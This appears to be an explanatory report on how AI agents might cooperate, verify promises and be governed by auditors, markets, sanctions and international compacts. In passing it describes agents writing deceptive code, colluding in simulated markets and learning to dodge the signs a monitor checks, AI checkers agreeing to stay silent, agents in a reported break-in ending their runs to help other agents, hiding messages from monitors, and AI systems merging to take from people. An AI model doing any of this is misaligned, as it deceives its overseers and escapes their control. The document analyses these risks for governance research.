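Language models can estimate what a program will do without proving it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

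That could be accurate enough to support cooperation. Suppose a cooperative program holds back if it classifies the other program as cooperative and races otherwise, and its classification is right with probability r. With the bay's payoffs, a cooperative program earns an average of 1 + 3r − r² million dollars against another cooperative program, while one that always races earns 5 − 4r against the same opponent. When r is 0.88, these are 2.87 and 1.48 million dollars. Cooperating earns more as long as r is above about 0.63. But the strategies in this test were not written to fool a reader, as a cheating firm's would be.

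Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play repeated games and revise them after reading the opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive often wrote misleading code, but they took only a moderate amount from cooperative opponents. When the researchers simulated selection among the agents, either cooperative or deceptive agents could take over in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximise their own score replaced both.

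In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) paired each of nine strategies written in plain English with every other, and each took a turn as the decider. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and applied the decider's to choose whether to split 60 units of money equally or keep it all. The strategy of sharing only with those that would share with it came first, always sharing came second to last, and always keeping the money came last. Two other models made the same decisions as Opus at least 96% of the time.

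Cooperation required a fairly small sacrifice in this game because each extra unit of money was worth less than the one before. Receiving one share made up for giving about five. When the winning strategy met a copy of itself, its rule allowed either both to share or both to keep the money. The model acting as judge chose sharing, so the result depended partly on its judgment. Opus also carried out exactly the strategy that others could read, whereas a real company could publish one strategy and follow another.

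### Why trained networks are hard to read

A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, not from a readable rule like FairBot's. Levine notes that even its engineers can often follow its reasoning only by reading the text it writes as it works, and newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Two agents could check that they run on the same model, but neither would learn what instructions the other's owner had given it. Even a full copy of those instructions would help only if the model that received them controlled what happened. One solution is for the model to write a short, readable program and hand over control to it. This could work well for a payment, which software can make by itself, but it is harder for a job that needs judgement, such as running a fishing fleet.

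Partial information about an opponent might be enough for cooperation, but Duclaux and colleagues found a sharp threshold in simulations with eight simple programs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a program could remove. In one version, programs cooperated only if they were at least 80% sure that their opponent was one they were willing to cooperate with. Every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency, but every simulated population ended up cooperating at 48%. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. If trained networks behave similarly, better tools for reading them might do little for cooperation until transparency passes some threshold.

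### Inspectors that can keep a secret

AI could also help people and states check each other's promises. Suppose two AI developers agree to limit their largest training runs, but neither will let the other look through its computers. They could jointly choose an AI auditor and the questions it should answer. The auditor would read each company's records, request any that seemed to be missing, and report only its answers and how good its access was. It would then delete its copies of the records.

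In the bay, raising the chance of detecting cheating from 25% to 90% would cut the weight that firms must put on the future for cooperation to hold from 0.8 to about 0.53. But developers in a race may need a large improvement in monitoring, because modest gains can encourage each to wait for the other to stop.

Such an auditor would have to be very accurate. If one party in 20 cheats, and the auditor catches 95% of cheaters but wrongly accuses 5% of honest parties, half of its accusations will be false. A dishonest company could also prepare fake records or run its secret work on computers the auditor never sees. Early prototypes could therefore test whether an auditor can tell a company's real systems from counterfeit ones.

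Countries could negotiate through a system similar to the software that could read the skipper's and the dealer's records without showing them to the other side. Each country's AI agent could give the country's war plans to a neutral mediator and receive only a proposed deal and an estimate of who would win a war, which would make sharing the plans less dangerous. Each side would still have a reason to exaggerate its strength unless the mediator could check its claims as an auditor would.

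Structured transparency would apply the same idea to public institutions. A government department would place its records in a secure store, where AI would compare them with its public statements. The system would report serious contradictions to a human inspector without publishing the records. Earlier checks like these might have helped in Britain's Post Office scandal, in which faults in an accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Developers could first try the method on public documents from old cases, such as the emails of the failed energy company Enron.

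In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes a broader vision in which AI agents find partners, negotiate and verify agreements for their users, in both the digital and physical worlds. Each agent would hold its own user's private information, instead of one AI system holding everyone's.

Some of the simpler pieces already exist. Language models can compare large collections of documents and identify the main terms of a contract. In 2024, researchers tested the Habermas Machine, which helps people who disagree find statements they can all support. But AI systems would need much stronger security and more reliable judgement before rival states could trust them with their secrets. Disputes that happen entirely online are easier to start with because the evidence is already digital.

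### Threats and races to commit

Technology that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Suppose firm A submits a program that holds back 40% of the time if B's program always holds back, and always races if B's program does anything else. B earns 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 million dollars by always holding back and at most 1 million by refusing, so it gives in. A then earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.2 million. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain almost any outcome in which each side gets at least what it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. In the bay, each firm can secure only 1 million, so very unfair deals can be equilibria.

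B would like to make the same demand first. If both rush to do so, their programs clash and each earns 1 million. Each side also has a reason to commit before it has learned much about the other or the fish. Waiting might reveal a better deal, but it might also let the other side commit first.

B could protect itself with a program that refuses any deal that gives B less than, say, 2.5 million. If A reads this program before choosing its own, A gains nothing by demanding a deal that leaves B with less. But if A has already committed to such a demand, B's refusal costs both firms money. A policy of refusing threats therefore works best when others know about it early and the parties roughly agree on what counts as a fair deal.

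The owners could also make clashes less harmful. Levine describes research by Oesterheld and Conitzer on ways to change agents' options so that no owner ends up worse off, however the agents would have played. For example, the firms could agree that when their agents' demands clash, the boats will stay in port half the time, so that each firm earns 2 million instead of 1 million. The agents would have to keep bargaining as if a clash still earned each firm only 1 million, because otherwise they might make bolder demands and clash more often.

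### When the wrong parties can trust each other

Conspirators often fail because they can't trust one another. Members of a cartel may secretly cut their prices, and someone planning a coup may report the others to the police. A confidential auditor could reassure both groups that their members are keeping their promises. Other people could use similar tools to organise against them. That might work fairly well against cartels, since buyers and regulators have time to respond, but less well against coups, because the plotters may need to succeed only once. Tools that help large groups discuss issues openly seem safer than tools that let small groups verify secret agreements.

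AI agents might also conspire against the people who oversee them. Some developers have AI systems check each other's work, which is useful only if the systems report what they find. Two systems may both keep quiet if each can verify that the other will. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face ended their own runs to get information for other agents. They suggest that developers should control what agents can learn about each other. How much they should be able to learn depends on the job, because the transparency that helps two agents keep a trade agreement could also help them hide mistakes.

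The operator of an intermediary that holds everyone's secrets could leak them, blackmail users or steer deals towards its friends. Open code, secure hardware and a choice of operators would make these abuses harder. Having several operators would offer less protection if they all relied on the same AI model, because its biases and blind spots would affect every deal. Rich companies and governments might also get these tools first and use them to organise against everyone else.

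AI systems might eventually coordinate much more easily than people can. Two systems could show each other their goals, build a successor that pursues a mixture of both, and hand it everything they control. Neither could break the agreement, because the successor would hold all the resources. People can't do this, so they might be at a disadvantage against AI systems that could.

If AI systems could merge, or verify each other's promises directly, one argument for expecting them to respect people's property would be weaker. The argument is that AI systems would need the same courts and contracts as people to deal with each other, so they might be reluctant to damage those institutions by robbing people. With less need for those institutions, they could agree to take from people while leaving their own arrangements intact.

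To merge, each system would still have to check that the other had shown its real goals and that the successor would pursue them, which would be extremely difficult with today's networks. The systems would also have to agree on how much weight to give each one's goals, and each would have a reason to exaggerate what it could win in a fight. Better tools for reading networks would make merging easier, but they would also help people see what AI systems were planning. Who benefits more may depend on whether people can use these tools before AI systems can use them on each other.

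## Institutions that reward and enforce cooperation

Two parties who can check each other's promises may be able to cooperate without outside help, but thousands of strangers who share a bay usually need institutions. These are lasting rules and the bodies that apply them, such as courts, regulators and fishing cooperatives. An institution can fine cheats, keep records of past conduct, divide a shared resource, or spread the gains so that more people have a reason to support it.

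In the fishing bay, sending out extra boats earns a firm 2 million dollars more than holding back if its neighbour holds back, and 1 million more if its neighbour races. If the average fine for racing were more than 2 million, each firm would do best to hold back whatever the other did, even if they never met again. An average fine of 1.5 million would help less, because a firm would still race if it expected its neighbour to hold back.

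To deter cheating, a regulator that catches a quarter of cheats has to set each fine above 8 million dollars, which is more than either firm can earn in a season. Better patrols would catch more cheats and so allow smaller fines, but each firm would rather the other paid for the patrols.

### Commons that users govern themselves

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes people who protected a shared resource without relying on a government or a private owner, which many economists had thought impossible. In Alanya, Turkey, about 100 fishers had quarrelled, sometimes violently, over the best fishing spots. They eventually listed every spot where a boat could set its nets without blocking another, and drew lots for these spots each September. Each boat moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone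 had a turn at the best spots. If anyone took a good spot out of turn, the fisher assigned to it that day would find them there.

Ostrom found that long-lasting arrangements for managing shared resources tended to have certain features in common. People knew who had a right to use the resource. The rules suited local conditions, and most of those who had to follow them could help change them. The monitors were users or answered to users. A first offence usually brought a small penalty, and repeated or serious offences brought larger ones. Members could settle disputes cheaply, and governments let them organise. Her cases mostly involved people who expected to live near each other for years, a condition AI agents don't meet.

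| Ostrom's condition | Do AI agents working at machine speed meet it? |
|---|---|
| Clear membership | Not by default, because one owner can create thousands of agents |
| Monitoring | Often, where software records every action, but agents may hide messages or act elsewhere |
| Graduated sanctions | Only if penalties arrive quickly and follow an agent that changes its name |
| A say in the rules | Only if the people behind the agents have one |
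| Cheap settlement of disputes | Often for simple cases, because software can check the records |

Graduated sanctions are probably the hardest to keep. Suppose an agent gains 10 dollars from each improper order and places 1,000 an hour. If its first warning comes after an hour, it has already made 10,000 dollars. Its owner can then spend 50 dollars on a new identity and start again with a clean record. A mild first penalty therefore works only if a new identity costs more than a first offence earns. A market could require a deposit from each new agent, pause any agent after a few suspicious orders, and set the penalty once someone has reviewed the case.

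### Designing an economy for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building such rules into the markets where agents trade with each other. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, expect these markets to emerge by accident and mix freely with the human economy unless people design them differently. The paper includes no experiments to test its designs.

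One design gives every user the same budget in a special currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing power. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would rather have someone else's share, including any money left over. Suppose Anna and Ben each start with 100 tokens. Anna buys a beach room for 60 and keeps 40, while Ben buys a room near the station for 20 and keeps 80. If the beach room is worth 50 tokens more than the station room to Anna but only 10 more to Ben, neither would swap their room and remaining tokens for the other's. If they bid in dollars and Ben were richer, he might outbid Anna for the beach room even though he only slightly preferred it.

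Equal budgets would therefore make it harder for richer people to outbid poorer ones, which is one problem with Krier's bargaining agents. But some agents would still be better at bidding than others, and people without agents would get nothing. If rich users could freely buy tokens from poor ones, they could also outbid them again, so the market would have to restrict the exchange of tokens for ordinary money.

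A separate currency could also help contain a crash. In 2010, share prices collapsed in a "flash crash" that researchers attribute largely to automated trading. If agents traded in their own currency, and people could limit how fast it was converted into dollars, a similar collapse might do less damage to the human economy. The two economies can't be separated completely, because an agent market that never affected the human economy would be useless. One company also can't create this separation alone, because its rivals could gain by connecting their agents more freely.

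Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each agent a permanent identifier and digitally signed credentials. A marketplace could certify that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before trading. Regulators could withdraw the credentials of an agent that broke the rules, and might ban trade with unregistered agents. To stop one person from claiming a thousand budgets, the system could require proof that each account belongs to a different person, perhaps from an iris scan or other people who vouch for the user.

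Reputation can spread cooperation as well as keep cheats away. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which agents that favour partners with good reputations trigger cooperation across a large population. These agents follow simple fixed rules, so real agents may have less effect.

### How far one organisation's rules reach

A company can impose any rules it likes on its own agents, but not on those of its customers or rivals. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. An insurer that runs every agent in its claims department can change or stop any of them. If it sends an agent to a marketplace shared with other companies, it depends on rules that all the companies have agreed to.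 On the open internet, its agent may meet others with no common authority over them.

Reid and colleagues argue that safety in shared and open settings depends increasingly on common rules, public infrastructure and collective action. They point to missing foundations, including standards for identifying agents and methods for testing many agents together. Individual companies and voluntary coalitions can't fill some of these gaps. For example, a marketplace can expel a dishonest agent, but it can't make other marketplaces do the same.

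### Written bans and enforced penalties

*Institutional AI* compared a rule that agents only read with one that software enforced. Two AI agents ran firms that each chose how much of two products to make. The firms could collude by each taking over the market for one product. The experiment ran the market 90 times with no rules, 90 times with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 times with penalties. In the runs with penalties, a program monitored the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspensions.

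| Rules | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban | 44% |
| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini agents was worse with the ban than without it. The penalties reduced collusion for all six combinations of models. The system rarely needed its harshest penalty, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. These results support the reasoning about fines in the bay, that penalties can make cooperation pay even for agents that care only about profit.

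However, the program looked for the same signs that the researchers used to score collusion, such as one firm dominating a product, and the agents received notices about what it was monitoring. The agents may have partly learned to avoid those signs, so the experiment doesn't show how much buyers gained. Profits fell by 16%, but fines made up part of that drop. The researchers acknowledge that firms could learn to game the fixed thresholds, and that markets with more than two firms need testing.

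### Agents that punish each other

Leaving punishment to the agents has worked less well. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested groups of four agents that each received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so an agent ended up with 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them. In one version, agents could then pay 1 token to take 3 from another. Five such punishments would cost a free rider 15 tokens, more than the 12 it gained by contributing nothing.

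When people play this game, the option to punish raises final contributions from about 3 tokens to 15. With the AI agents, the same option lowered contributions slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on model size. Three of the six models tended to punish those who gave more. The largest tended to punish those who gave less, as people usually do, but its contributions still fell a little. All six models were from Qwen 2.5, an old model family, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Teo's software also counted unreadable answers as decisions not to punish, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

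*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which groups of seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, agents chose whether to join an institution that allowed rewards and punishments. Llama 3.3 70B joined almost every time and contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, about as much as people do. OpenAI's o1-mini joined 28% of the time and contributed 5.4. One version of o3-mini always joined but contributed only 11.1, so joining did not guarantee cooperation. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 and gave about 20 rewards for every punishment, whereas people punish more often than they reward.

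These models are all old now, and newer ones may punish more sensibly. Until someone shows that they do, an outside enforcer with fixed rules looks safer than letting agents fine each other.

### When nobody is responsible

Agents can also fail each other when their interests don't conflict. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than 1,000 dollars per patient on average, but no program could do both in the test. Of the 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them at 4,000 dollars each and discharge the other 73 patients at 500 dollars each, an average of 1,445 dollars.

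The researchers compared one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. More capable models therefore don't reliably make teams safer or less safe.

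The team's agents often tested only their own part of the program, and were less likely than the single agent to fix a danger they found. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after a human tendency to leave an emergency to other bystanders. When they accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, found harm and tried to fix it, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. These differences explained the gap less well on the news task.

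The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged across the models.

| Change to the team | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A group chat | 12.5 |
| A written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One programmer with authority over safety | 26.4 |
| Both the specification and the safety lead | 31.8 |

Neither group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped in either task, and the gain from chat could be due to chance. In the sepsis task, even telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not close the gap. The safety lead and the specification each had uneven effects across models, but together they worked fairly consistently. A named agent with the power to change anyone's work seems to matter more than extra discussion. The result may not apply to models from other companies, or to rival firms,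 which would have to agree on a safety lead and let it overrule them.

### Liability, competition law and reporting

Public law can bind people who never agreed to a market's rules. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives an agent's owner a reason to prevent it. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of causing 100,000 dollars of damage, and a safeguard costing 2,000 dollars would cut the chance to 1%. The safeguard prevents 4,000 dollars of damage on average, so an owner who would have to pay for all the damage will buy it. But if the owner has only 30,000 dollars to lose, the safeguard saves them just 1,200 dollars on average, so they won't buy it. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive if insurers charged less to owners with good safeguards.

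Deciding who should pay is harder when several agents cause harm together. The fault may lie with a model's developer, the company that deployed it, a user, a hacker or the way the agents interacted. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as a single legal entity, much as the law treats a corporation. Victims would then not have to prove which agent was at fault. The owners would still have to divide the damages among themselves, and a court would have to decide which agents belonged to the group.

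Competition law has a different gap, because pricing agents can keep prices high without any agreement. Most countries ban agreements to fix prices, but a seller that independently chooses a high price usually breaks no law. A regulator could instead penalise suspicious patterns in the market, as the program in *Institutional AI* did. But a firm may dominate the market for a product because its costs are lower, so the regulator would need to know firms' costs to avoid punishing efficiency.

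Slowing down price changes would probably not be enough to prevent collusion. In Lee's simulated market, collusion could last if sellers valued the next period's profit at least 0.54 times as much as the current period's. For sellers who value next year's profit half as much as this year's, a rule would have to fix prices for almost 11 months at a time to bring them below that threshold.

Reporting rules require companies to disclose harm they would rather hide. A report can help others protect themselves, but it embarrasses the company that files it. Britain's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require operators of essential services, data centres and some IT firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). That may be soon enough to warn other organisations, though too late to protect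 the first victim, since attackers' agents have broken into an organisation within 90 minutes.

### Agreements between states

National laws stop at the border, so on 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts check developers' work, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain hopes to reach an agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies.

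The proposal has no enforcement mechanism so far. The announcement mentions no inspectors with a right of entry, no penalties and no court. As a reward, Britain would share the expertise of its AI Security Institute with other countries. The institute also plans to publish details of new standards for discussion.

Getting the most important countries to join may be difficult. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs the United States and China on board. When India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a global compact on AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, the US had already rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control", as the Deccan Herald reported. In September 2026, a meeting in North Carolina produced the AI Prosperity Compact, whose scope includes industrial growth and worker training.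 Support for its aims is voluntary, according to the text published by the G20 Research Group.

A voluntary compact could achieve more if the race between countries is a stag hunt, because incident reports and independent checks could give each country reason to expect restraint from the others. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, only a penalty or reward would change a country's choice. Countries could penalize rule-breakers without a world court, for example by refusing to sell them advanced chips. But the countries that refused would lose trade, so each would prefer to leave the penalty to the others.

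Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain plans to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, although some in parliament want stronger domestic oversight. Common rules would reduce the risk that developers move to countries with weaker ones. But waiting for them would delay national measures, such as a law on incident reporting, that could take effect without other countries' consent.

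### Capture, escape and speed

People who run an institution can use it to benefit themselves. A marketplace that certifies agents could give its own agents the best credentials and withdraw those of a successful competitor. If sellers pay for their certificates, the issuer also has a reason to be lenient. The system in *Institutional AI* publishes its rules in advance and records every penalty in a log that nobody can alter, which would make favouritism easier to spot, but powerful firms could still influence the rules before they are published.

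Even fair rules can protect large firms from small ones. If registration and audits cost a million dollars a year, they take 0.1% of revenue from a firm with sales of a billion, but 20% from one with sales of 5 million. Having fewer firms might make the race to build powerful AI safer, but it would also weaken competition for customers. Lighter rules for small firms would help where the danger grows with a firm's size, but they make less sense where a small firm's agent could do as much damage as a large firm's.

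Sanctions also become less effective when offenders can leave. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, o1-mini avoided the group with sanctions 72% of the time. A company facing a tax on automation could similarly move the work abroad. An institution can keep members by offering something they can't get elsewhere, such as access to customers who deal only with registered agents. Offenders who stay may still go undetected, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents could evade monitoring by hiding messages in ordinary communication.

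Speed is a serious problem for human inspectors but less of one for software. In the market experiment, the first penalty took effect after about five rounds on average, and a program can check five rounds even if they last only five seconds. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose automated overseers that can freeze an account at once and pass only the hardest cases to people. Wrongful freezes would also do harm, particularly to a small seller who had to wait days for a person to review the case.

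Limits on what agents can do between checks would give people more time to intervene. If an agent can spend at most 500 dollars an hour and a review takes two hours, it can misspend no more than 1,000 dollars before someone steps in. But 10,000 agents making the same mistake could misspend 10 million dollars, so the limit would also have to cover the combined spending of agents that share an owner or a model.
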